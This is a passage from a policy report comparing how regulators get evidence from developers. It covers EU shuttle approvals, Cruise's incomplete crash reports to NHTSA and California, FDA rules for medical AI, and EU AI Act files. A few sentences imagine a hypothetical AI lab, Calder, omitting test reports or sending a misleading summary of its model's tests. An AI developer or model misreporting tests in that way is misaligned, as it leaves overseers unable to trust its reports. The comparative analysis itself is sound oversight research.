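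The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation. Some governments wanted to finish it early, while others worried that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the responsible working party sent the guidance to the forum in September, for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. If the regulation takes effect in January, authorities will judge safety cases without agreed guidance for at least a month, and two of them could ask for quite different evidence for the same claim.

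### Recognising an approval without seeing the evidence

The differences between authorities matter because an approval by one counts in other countries. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. According to the European Commission (2025), manufacturers can therefore work to one set of rules, knowing that the other members will treat their products as complying with national law. Type approvals under the EU's own regulation also count in every member state.

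If one country approves the shuttle after its assessor has inspected the retained analysis, officials in a second country must accept the approval, although they have not read the analysis, chosen any of the spot checks or witnessed a test. They rely on the first government's judgement of evidence that neither government holds.

In January 2026, when the working party was reviewing the draft, Switzerland's representative asked whether the paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. According to the meeting report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the United Kingdom's representative answered that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals. The delegate's explanation is not binding, but it fits the logic of the agreement, in which the granting authority does the assessment and the others do not need the staff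 to repeat it. Australia, for example, belongs to the agreement but issues no type approvals, so it can only receive them.

If every country inspected the hazard analysis for itself instead, the manufacturer would have to show its most confidential work to dozens of authorities, and each might ask for different changes. A small country may also get a better assessment from a larger neighbour's specialists than from its own staff.

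Still, a receiving country may learn very little about the assessment. The European Commission's regulation has a template for the results that the authority attaches to the approval certificate, and this template is much shorter than the technical service's report. It covers the chosen test scenarios, the reasons for choosing them and the results. It has no heading for the assessor's review of the manufacturer's safety analysis or for the individual test reports. The receiving country could therefore learn from the attachment that the shuttle had passed the hidden-pedestrian test without learning that the assessor had worried about low sun.

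EU countries have some protection after approval. They may still regulate where and how driverless vehicles operate on their roads, and the regulation does not oblige them to designate any area or route. Every EU approval authority, not just the one that granted the approval, may also request the data behind the manufacturer's reports from the road. These powers are most useful to a country that already knows what to look for. A country could keep the shuttle off streets full of parked vans, but it would need a reason to single out those streets, and the road data may not provide one until someone has been hurt.

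A single assessment is also likely to cover more vehicles in future. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type across the Union each year. The European Commission now considers it appropriate to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves, and added the stricter parking requirements for that purpose.

Receiving countries could learn more if the granting authority shared the technical service's full report, and the manufacturer's files could still stay in its offices. The members of the 1958 agreement already have a secure database for exchanging approval documents, which holds about 153,300 approvals uploaded by 23 authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Guidance for the UN's regulation on vehicle cybersecurity already has authorities upload cybersecurity information there, which is a precedent for sharing sensitive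 material. The full report would probably need redaction, and the receiving country would still have only the assessor's account of the hazard analysis. But its officials could see which parts she had checked and ask her about the rest.

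## Cruise in California: an incomplete account of a robotaxi crash

European authorities can approve a driverless vehicle without holding the manufacturer's hazard analysis, so they depend on the manufacturer to show them the right files. US regulators depended similarly on Cruise, a robotaxi operator majority-owned by General Motors (GM), after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise had a video of its car dragging a pedestrian along the street, but it did not mention the dragging in its first briefings to three regulators or in its first two written reports to the federal government.

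The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and operating driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately regulates robotaxi services. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency, collects crash reports and investigates possible defects.

The most detailed account of the case is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise and GM had hired the firm, whose lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They interviewed no regulators, so the report is better evidence of what Cruise knew than of what officials saw.

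### What Cruise knew by the next morning

At about 9:29 p.m. a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road against a red light, and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit the woman and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

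Cruise soon had several records of the crash. Within minutes it had a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert staff until 6:28. A contractor at the scene also took more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood, and these were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

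At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's technical data that it might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting of more than 100 people at 6:00, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. By noon engineers had a graph of the car's movements.

The leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. They decided not to correct the company's public statement. For the rest of the day, Cruise's press staff showed reporters a video that ended at the impact and told them the car had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards. The dragging apparently became public only on 6 October, when *Forbes* reported it based on a city politician's account.

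### Written reports to NHTSA

On the morning of 3 October, Cruise offered to brief NHTSA, which asked it to cover how the car had moved before and after the impact. Cruise's staff met to prepare for a question about the second movement, which a company lawyer called the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes of the meeting. They planned to play the 45-second video and answer whatever officials asked.

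The briefing began at 10:30 a.m. The engineer showing the video had a poor internet connection at home, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. According to at least two people who were there, he paused the video after the impact to take questions and did not restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA had asked for a copy of the video, and Cruise sent the full version at 1:40 p.m.

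At 2:37 p.m. Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. NHTSA's crash-reporting order calls for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's report ended with the collision. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging. One of the two people who had to approve it was the lawyer whose concern appeared in the morning's notes. Colleagues made small changes to the draft, such as replacing "launching" with "deflecting" in the description of how the Nissan hit the woman, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

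A second report was due within ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One said there was none, but he meant only that he had heard nothing about her medical condition. On 10 October the paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates, and no lawyer checked the report. Cruise finally described the car "pulling the individual forward" in a recall notice on 2 November and in its third crash report the next day, after GM urged it to add the detail.

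Cruise's lawyers later drafted an explanation for staff, arguing that the report was meant to notify NHTSA of the crash and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video. Quinn Emanuel found the first argument hard to reconcile with the wording of NHTSA's order. The second was also weak, because Cruise's staff agreed that NHTSA had not seen the whole video clearly during the briefing.

NHTSA received the video that exposed the omission about an hour before it received the incomplete report. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) quotes the agency as saying it discovered the missing details by viewing the video, which it had requested. NHTSA told Cruise about its concern on 13 October and opened an investigation three days later.

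The Cruise case is a good argument for making companies file some raw evidence alongside their summaries. Raw evidence worked here partly because the video was only 45 seconds long. If Calder sent a regulator millions of test answers with a misleading summary, the regulator could have the evidence for months without finding the part that contradicted the summary.

### A video shown to the DMV

At 8:28 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise executive emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that omitted the dragging. Cruise then played a video at a meeting at 11:30 and again waited for questions. The DMV did not get its own copy of the video that day.

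The two sides disagree about what officials saw. The California DMV maintained in its *Order of Suspension* that the footage ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that the company had played the 45-second video, though the connection had failed again and some could not say whether the dragging was visible. The remaining employee agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined the engineer's computer but could not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that officials probably could not see the dragging.

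With a copy, DMV staff could have watched the video again that afternoon, and later investigators could have seen exactly what Cruise had provided. The DMV also had no written crash report from Cruise to compare with the briefing. According to Cruise, the department's crash form applied only to vehicles on a testing permit, and this car was operating under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

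The department later learned about the second movement from another agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for footage from nine cameras, from a minute before the impact until police had the car disabled, and set a deadline of midnight. Cruise missed the deadline because it wanted to show the video at a meeting before uploading it.

At that meeting, on 13 October, Cruise presented about nine minutes of footage from six cameras. It left out the low front cameras, which gave the clearest view of the impact and the dragging. Cruise employees recalled an official objecting that this was not the video the department had seen before and asking for the nine-camera view. The remark supports Cruise's claim that it had shown nine-camera footage on 3 October, but does not establish that officials saw the end of that footage. Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day as the 13 October meeting.

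On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the department's power to act immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to the public. The grounds included the car's behaviour and the fact that Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain why it had not at first shared complete and unedited data, and hand over everything it had given NHTSA for the federal investigation. The last requirement let the DMV get the same records as NHTSA without having to guess which ones existed.

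### A regulator that did not know what to ask for

The CPUC knew even less. A Cruise representative called one of its analysts at about 12:30 p.m. on 3 October and followed talking points that did not mention the dragging. The analyst asked whether anyone had been riding in the car. The representative said he had offered to show her the video and she had declined, but she declared under oath that he had made no such offer. Quinn Emanuel found some support for his account in messages Cruise staff had exchanged before the dispute arose.

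Even if he did offer it, the analyst had little reason to think the end of the video mattered. As far as she knew, a car had hit someone whom another driver had thrown into its path. Nobody had mentioned a second movement, so she could not ask about it or request the contractor's photographs and the engineers' graph.

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, and this time it played properly. Cruise did not mention the dragging to them either, but they watched the video as many as six times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. Cruise had not yet told the CPUC about the dragging.

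On 5 October the CPUC asked Cruise for information about the crash, including any video, and gave it 14 days to reply. Cruise replied on the last day, 19 October, with the full video and a written answer. In the answer, Cruise said that the car had tried to pull out of its lane, but still did not mention that the car had dragged the woman.

A company could reduce this problem by giving every regulator a list of its incident records with the first notice of a crash, and adding new records as they came in. The list would not have to include sensitive footage. It could still be incomplete, but a regulator that later discovered an unlisted video would have clear proof of the omission. Regulators faced a similar problem in 2026, when AI laboratories were slow to disclose incidents involving their models.

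### Intent and penalties

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Its main argument was that a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA or played it for city officials the day after the crash.

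Some evidence did suggest an intent to deceive. One interviewee had heard that a colleague came out of the DMV meeting feeling the company had "dodged a bullet", and another recalled a similar comment about being lucky that officials had not asked. The lawyers thought this relief did not prove that anyone had planned to deceive officials. They also had limited evidence about what some employees knew. The incident database recorded who had opened it, but not who had looked at the photographs.

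The argument about the video is fairly persuasive for the briefings but less so for the written reports, because a company can send a regulator an awkward video and still hope that nobody studies it.

Federal prosecutors criminally charged Cruise over its reporting to NHTSA, alleging that it provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors put a charge on hold while the company meets certain terms. The agreement runs for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Prosecutors said Cruise admitted the charge and accepted responsibility, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

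A company may settle a case to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the agreement does not show which employees, if any, meant to deceive NHTSA. But the admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion ten months earlier. It deserves more weight than that conclusion on the question of the written report, because Cruise made it against its own interest.

NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024. Its *Consent Order* records that Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four to add necessary details about what the driving system had done, so the October omission was not the only one. Cruise also had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

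Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case. Fortune's *GM facing Justice Department investigation* (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million, and the two sides eventually settled for $112,500. The three payments total about $2.1 million, but the loss of trust probably cost Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations in every city, recalled 950 vehicles to change their software and cut its workforce by 24 percent. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left the company.

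### California's revised permit rules

California has since rewritten its rules for driverless vehicles. The DMV held three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, and completed the rules on 28 April 2026. The new rules allow heavy driverless lorries on the state's roads. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed.

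The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a manufacturer that wants a deployment permit to submit "a comprehensive description of a safety case", supported by a description of the evidence. On that wording, the manufacturer files a summary and can keep the complete safety case and the underlying data unless the DMV asks for more. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes the DMV as requiring "a structured safety case", which could mean the whole document, but the regulation is narrower.

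The summary must cover five subjects:

- malfunctions
- hazards that arise when the system works as designed
- the safety of the artificial intelligence
- cybersecurity
- day-to-day operations

It must also include a set of "core safety information", and the manufacturer must justify leaving out any item that does not apply, so the DMV can spot some gaps. The DMV may also consult outside experts and request any further information it considers necessary to assess safety.

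The maker of the driverless shuttle, for example, would have to describe its simulations in the application, and the DMV could then ask for the 4,000 individual runs.

Manufacturers must file other evidence directly. Before applying, most must test for at least 50,000 miles on public roads, and makers of heavy lorries must complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. Manufacturers report their mileage and certain braking events in a fixed electronic format. Companies whose vehicles can drive without a human ready to take over must also report when a vehicle gets stuck.

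The application must include copies of the collision reports that the manufacturer sent to NHTSA in the previous year. This requirement makes it harder for a manufacturer to give the DMV and NHTSA different accounts, but it would not have exposed Cruise's omission, because the DMV would have received the same incomplete report.

More surprisingly, the rules on crash data set no minimum recording time after an impact, which is when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian. They require a vehicle to have a recorder that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Cruise's own cameras did record the dragging, but a manufacturer could meet this requirement with a recorder that stopped too early to capture it.

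The DMV also has more ways to respond to a problem. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather in which its vehicles operate. The department could use these powers while it waits for missing records, without shutting down the whole service.

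### Federal guidance on safety cases

On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket for guidance that would include a chapter on safety cases. Guidance can describe a good safety case, but it cannot by itself oblige manufacturers to file one. NHTSA has the legal power to make companies file reports or answer specific questions, and it cited that power in its order against Cruise. It could use the same power to demand evidence that a manufacturer had kept, if its staff knew enough to ask the right question.

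## Medical AI at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA expects the maker of medical software to file a hazard analysis before selling the product, whereas under European rules the maker of a driverless shuttle keeps its hazard analysis in-house. How much of the remaining design and test record the medical software company files depends on how badly a software failure could hurt someone.

Much medical AI reaches the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

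The manufacturer also keeps a design history file, which records how it designed and tested the device. It submits some of these records to the agency with its application and keeps the rest on file for inspectors. The FDA's guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) specifies which records to submit and which to keep on file, and warns companies against assembling the file long after the work is done. A late file can raise doubts about whether the company controlled its design process.

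### Basic and Enhanced documentation

The 2023 guidance has two levels of documentation, Enhanced and Basic. Enhanced applies if a failure or flaw in the software could create a situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic applies to all other software. The word "probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks. The company proposes a level and explains its choice, and the FDA can ask for more information during the review.

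The company must judge the risk as if its own safeguards were absent. A hospital infusion pump that could deliver the wrong dose needs Enhanced documentation even if it has an alarm to warn the nurse. By the same test, Calder could not justify the lower documentation level by showing that its model refuses dangerous requests.

| Item | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen level, with reasons | Filed | Filed |
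| Description of the software | Filed | Filed |
| Risk management file, including the hazard analysis | Filed | Filed |
| Requirements specification (what the software must do) | Filed | Filed |
| Architecture diagrams | Filed | Filed |
| Design specification (how the software meets each requirement) | Kept in the design history file | Filed |
| Development, configuration and maintenance practices | Summary filed | Summary filed, plus the full configuration and maintenance plans |
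| Testing | Summary of all testing filed, plus the protocol and report for tests of the whole system | The same, plus protocols and reports for tests of single units and of units working together |
| History of tested versions | Filed | Filed |
| Known defects left unfixed | Filed | Filed |

Seven of the ten items are the same at both levels. The levels differ in the detailed design, the lower-level tests and the plans for managing changes. Instead of describing its development practices, a company at either level may give the FDA a signed declaration that it conforms to an international standard for medical software.

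The filed hazard analysis can also serve as a partial index of the records the company keeps. The FDA suggests that companies number each hazard and trace it to the requirement, design entry and tests that address it. A Basic filing might therefore cite a unit test by number while the test report stays with the company. A reviewer who doubts a safeguard then knows which report to request, whereas European vehicle assessors have no such index.

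Other filed items make it harder for a company to leave out bad news. The version history covers every version the company formally tested, and even a Basic filing must describe deliberate changes made after failed tests. If Calder had to file the equivalent, it would be harder for it to omit nine of its forty tests, although it could still omit a test that revealed no defect and led to no change.

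The FDA's 2005 guidance sorted software into major, moderate and minor levels of concern. The 2021 draft moved to two levels, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues a Draft Guidance for Content of Premarket Submissions*. FDA slides report that some commenters on the draft wanted more flexible criteria so that they would have less to document. The final version lets makers of even the highest-risk class of devices argue for the Basic level if the danger comes from something other than the software. One of its examples is an implanted pressure sensor, where the danger comes from the implant and the surgery.

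### Stroke-flagging software at each level

In July 2026 the FDA cleared iSchemaView's Rapid Vessel Occlusion, or Rapid VO. The software examines CT scans of the brain's arteries and alerts clinicians when it detects a possible large blockage, which can cause a stroke. Clinicians still read every scan in the usual way, so the alert mainly affects which patient they look at first. The FDA (2026) published the clearance letter together with the company's summary, and neither states the software's documentation level.

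In the guidance's examples, a phone app that warns people of an irregular heartbeat needs only Basic documentation, partly because it does not replace normal diagnosis and users should not assume they are healthy if it gives no warning. A hospital alarm for sepsis needs Enhanced documentation because a patient could die if it failed to sound. Rapid VO seems closer to the sepsis alarm, since a delay in treating a blocked brain artery can also kill or disable someone.

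Suppose the company has identified a risk that its software will miss a blockage on a scan made of very thin slices. At the Basic level, it would submit that hazard, the range of slice thicknesses the software must handle, a diagram of the parts that process the scan, and the results of testing the whole system. The design of the component that prepares thin slices, and the tests of that component alone, would stay in the design history file. At the Enhanced level, the company would submit those too.

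In practice, the levels may differ less for this type of product. A separate federal regulation on triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, lists the design specification as an example of appropriate documentation. The FDA may therefore expect the specification even from a company at the Basic level. The main difference would then be the lower-level test reports and the change-management plans.

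The company published its main test results in some detail. Three neuroradiologists judged whether each scan showed a blockage, and the majority decided. The software flagged 95.6 percent of the 113 positive scans, missing five, and wrongly flagged about 16 of the 169 negative ones. Four of the five misses were on scans with slices thinner than 0.625 mm, where the software found 21 of 25 blockages. A hospital that uses thin slices would want to know this and could not have learned it from the overall figure.

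Some of the figures in the summary do not agree with each other:

- One passage gives 631 as the number of cases used to develop the software, and another gives 6,264.
- The main result supposedly covers blockages in three locations, but the breakdown of the same 113 scans includes 23 from a fourth.
- The average time to an alert is 3.3 minutes, or about 198 seconds, and the limit is under 196 seconds. The software met the limit only if rounding has hidden an average just below it.

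These discrepancies may be drafting errors or differences in definition, and the FDA's reviewers had more information than the public summary contains. An outside reader cannot resolve them, but an inspector could by comparing the summary with the case lists and timing logs in the company's files. The regulation on triage software calls for a description of the test data and the results, but does not mention filing the scans themselves.

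### Updates under a predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer that retrains its model must ordinarily notify the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA approves the plan, later updates that follow it need no new filing.

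A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes to a device, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's final guidance on these plans for AI devices. It also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). In 2026, the FDA's order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* created a category of radiology software whose name includes the term "predetermined change control plan".

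Rapid VO's plan allows four kinds of update. The company may adjust how the software reads image files, retrain it for new CT scanners, retrain it on more data if its accuracy drifts by more than 10 percent, or make it run faster. The company may not extend the software to another type of scan.

After retraining, the company must test the new version on the original cases, on new cases and on both together. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval must be at least 80 percent for both the overall detection rate and the rate of correct negatives. The new version must also pass a non-inferiority test in each subgroup, meaning it may not do worse than the authorised version by more than a set margin. The subgroups are defined by factors including scanner manufacturer, sex, age and the location of the blockage.

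The overall floor is fairly loose. A new version could miss about 14 of another 113 positive scans and still pass, compared with five for the version the FDA cleared. The subgroup tests are supposed to prevent a decline of that size, but the public summary leaves out their margins. Some subgroups are also too small to be very informative. Only three positive scans came from Toshiba machines, and the software found two of them.

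The summary describes its published subgroup results as the baseline for judging future updates, but it divides patients at ages 40 and 60, while the plan divides them at 65. Someone checking an update would therefore need patient-level results to recalculate the baseline for the plan's age groups, and might have to get those results from the company.

Under the plan, the FDA approves the test method and the pass mark before the update exists. The company later runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and releases it. According to the FDA's letter, the company must record its changes and approvals in its Medical Device File, part of the quality records that inspectors can examine. An official might first see the test results for a retrained version months after hospitals began using it.

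Hospitals may learn about the results sooner, because each update comes with a new label that describes the change, gives the current accuracy and alert times, and lists all earlier updates made under the plan. An inspector can compare the label with the company's records. A company that misreported a result internally would probably have to repeat the error on a label.

The manufacturer is also the first to decide whether a change fits the plan. The fourth kind of update allows the company to speed up the software by "pruning" the model, provided that its weights and clinical outputs do not change. Pruning normally removes some of a model's weights, so it is hard to reconcile with the condition that the weights stay the same. If a company goes outside its plan and the change could significantly affect safety, it must file a new notification, and selling the device without one is illegal.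 But the FDA may not learn of the change until it inspects the records.

The time saved benefits patients, because software that has become less accurate on a hospital's new scanner stays less accurate while its replacement waits for review. Rapid VO's review took only 28 days from receipt to clearance, but many others take longer because the agency pauses them to ask for better evidence.

### The refusal to exempt radiology AI from filing

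In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let certain manufacturers sell new radiology products without a 510(k) filing. The proposal covered four types of software, including triage software such as Rapid VO. Each manufacturer would have assessed the risk of its own product and drawn up a proportionate plan for monitoring it after release. In effect, most of the evidence for a new product would have become audit-only.

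The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the requested exemption for radiology AI devices could let entirely new products, including ones with novel designs or data sources, enter clinical use without FDA review. The agency received more than 45 comments before the February 2026 deadline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most comments opposed the request, and the FDA denied it on 1 April.

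The agency based its refusal partly on its own files. Carey reports that it examined all the 510(k) notifications it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided radiology. It had put every one on hold before clearing it, always at least partly because of deficiencies in the test methods or results. In many cases the manufacturer already had another such product authorised.

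This is good evidence that officials find problems when they read test reports before release. But the FDA was describing its own work, and a deficiency could be anything from an unclear explanation to a failed test. The finding also covers only one product code.

The petitioner argued that radiologists would easily notice a product that worked badly, since they look at the same images. The FDA replied that the correct answer is often unknown at the time. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether it was right, and by then an error may already have harmed the patient. Reports from clinics are therefore a poor substitute for reviewing test results in advance.

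The agency suggested change control plans as a way to achieve some of the petition's aims, but its own evidence is reason for some caution about those plans too. If experienced manufacturers regularly submit deficient testing, some will probably make mistakes when they test an update. Reviewing the plan beforehand can catch a bad method, but if a company applies a good method carelessly, nobody outside the company will have checked the bad result.

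### Inspectors' access to internal audits

Inspections matter more when the manufacturer keeps the evidence for updates, and the rules for inspections have changed. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) brought the US rules closer to the international standard that other countries use. The resulting Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It drops some familiar terms, and the design history file becomes the "design and development file", according to the *QMSR Resource Hub*, a guide from Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software.

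The old regulation exempted three kinds of record from routine inspection: internal audits, supplier audits, and reports of senior managers' reviews of the quality system. The new *Quality Management System Regulation* has no such exemption, and the FDA confirms in its answers to frequently asked questions that inspectors now have authority to examine all three.

Inspectors may also review quality records from before February 2026. The FDA makes no exception for the three kinds of record newly opened to inspection, so an inspector could apparently read an internal audit from 2024, even though its author had good reason to expect that the agency would not see it.

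For Rapid VO, an inspector could already ask for the test report on a retrained model. She can now also ask whether the company's own auditors examined the retraining process, what they criticised and whether managers did anything about it. Releasing an update despite knowing that the process was unreliable is more serious than making an isolated mistake, and the test report alone might not show which the company did.

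The objection to this access is that it discourages candour. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device*, a law firm's account of the change, explains that the old policy was meant to encourage companies to examine themselves and their suppliers thoroughly. A frank audit report shows an inspector where the company has failed. An auditor who knows that the FDA may read the report has a reason to choose safer subjects, use softer words, or raise the worst problems in conversation instead.

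The FDA replies that manufacturers already have to give these documents to other regulators, so showing them to its inspectors adds no burden. It also regards them as ordinary business records that should be readily available.

That is a better response to a complaint about cost than to one about candour. It still partly addresses candour, because a company that sells in several countries has been writing its audits for outside readers for years. A company that sells only in the United States may not have been, and an international company may write differently for an agency that can take enforcement action against it. The FDA could reduce this deterrent to candour by treating a problem that a company found and fixed more leniently than one it found and ignored.

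It is too early to know whether audits have become less frank. RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* describes an FDA official's review of the first inspection findings, from February to mid-April 2026. Risk management was the most common subject, followed by problems with outsourcing. Findings like these show what inspectors noticed, so a company that had stopped writing down its worst problems might look better in them.

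Access to supplier audits may be especially useful, because manufacturers often pay outside laboratories to test their devices and then file the results. The FDA has raised concerns about the integrity of data from certain testing laboratories and has encouraged manufacturers to use accredited ones, according to FDA Law Blog. A test report from an unreliable laboratory can look normal in an application. Evidence of the problem might appear in the laboratory's raw data, or in a supplier audit where the manufacturer recorded its own doubts.

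### Credibility reports for AI in drug applications

The FDA has taken a more flexible approach to AI in drug development. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on models that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. For example, a model might predict which patients in a trial are at risk of a dangerous side effect and need to stay in hospital for monitoring.

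Under the draft, the company would write a credibility assessment report explaining why the model can be trusted for that particular job. It would describe how it tested the model, the results, and any departures from its test plan. The company would discuss with the agency whether to file the report with its application or keep it and produce it on request, for instance during an inspection.

For device software, the documentation level gives every company the same starting point. The draft on drugs leaves more to discussion, which suits models whose uses range from a minor check on a factory line to providing the main evidence about a side effect. But the agency could end up with quite different records from two companies with similar models. Under the NRC's reliance rule, the report would have to be submitted whenever staff relied on it for a safety finding.

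If the report stays with the company, the application may contain the model's predictions without the evidence that they are reliable. An official reconsidering the drug five years later would be in much the same position as the FDA was with the diabetes study.

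## The EU AI Act: files kept by the provider and reports sent to the AI Office

The EU AI Act of 2024 specifies what a company files and what it keeps for each kind of AI, whereas the FDA's draft on drugs leaves filing to discussion. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, usually keeps its technical file and shows it to an authority on request. Companies also keep the basic documentation for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also send safety reports on the most capable of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

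The Act calls the company that develops an AI product and puts it on the market the provider.

### High-risk systems and the ten-year file

AI counts as high-risk if it has a sensitive use in a field such as hiring, credit scoring, education or law enforcement. It also counts if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. Under Article 11, the provider of hiring software must write a technical file before selling the product. Annex IV requires the file to cover the system's purpose and design, its training data and the provider's risk management, and to include all test reports, signed and dated. A provider that ran forty tests but filed only thirty-one reports would break this rule, although an official reading the file might not notice.

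Under Article 43, the provider of hiring software then checks its own work, declares that the system complies and starts selling it, without having to show the file to any authority first. The provider enters the system in an EU database, so authorities know that it exists, but the entry does not include the file. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. If an authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to hand over whatever the authority needs to check compliance.

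The Act requires providers to keep the logs that a system generates in use for a much shorter minimum of six months. If a rejected applicant complains after a year, the authority can read how the provider tested the software but may find no record of how the software ranked her.

Some systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. These are mainly biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose providers have not fully applied official technical standards. Many medical devices also need an outside assessment, under separate rules.

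Annex VII requires the provider of a biometric system to send its technical file to the notified body with its application. The notified body can demand access to the training and test data and run its own tests. If all other reasonable checks have failed to establish whether the system complies, the notified body can also examine the trained model. Because the file goes to a certifier, the regulator still has to ask for it.

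Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and data. An authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons and needs the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. An official who suspects that hiring software discriminates against older applicants would start with the test reports, then run invented applications through the system, and could ask for the code only if she still had no answer.

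Authorities have not used these powers on high-risk systems, because the duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring software and other sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

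### Documentation for general-purpose models

Calder's model can write code, answer questions and summarise documents, so it is a general-purpose model. Article 53 requires Calder to keep up-to-date documentation of the model and provide it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and size, how Calder trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took.

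The Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, turns this list into a Model Documentation Form. A label on each item shows whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. They send the items meant for authorities only when the AI Office asks for them and states its legal basis and purpose.

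The AI Office knows from the form exactly which items to ask for, but the form mostly describes what the model is and how Calder built it. Most of the evidence about whether the model is dangerous falls under the rules for models with systemic risk.

### The safety framework and the Model Report

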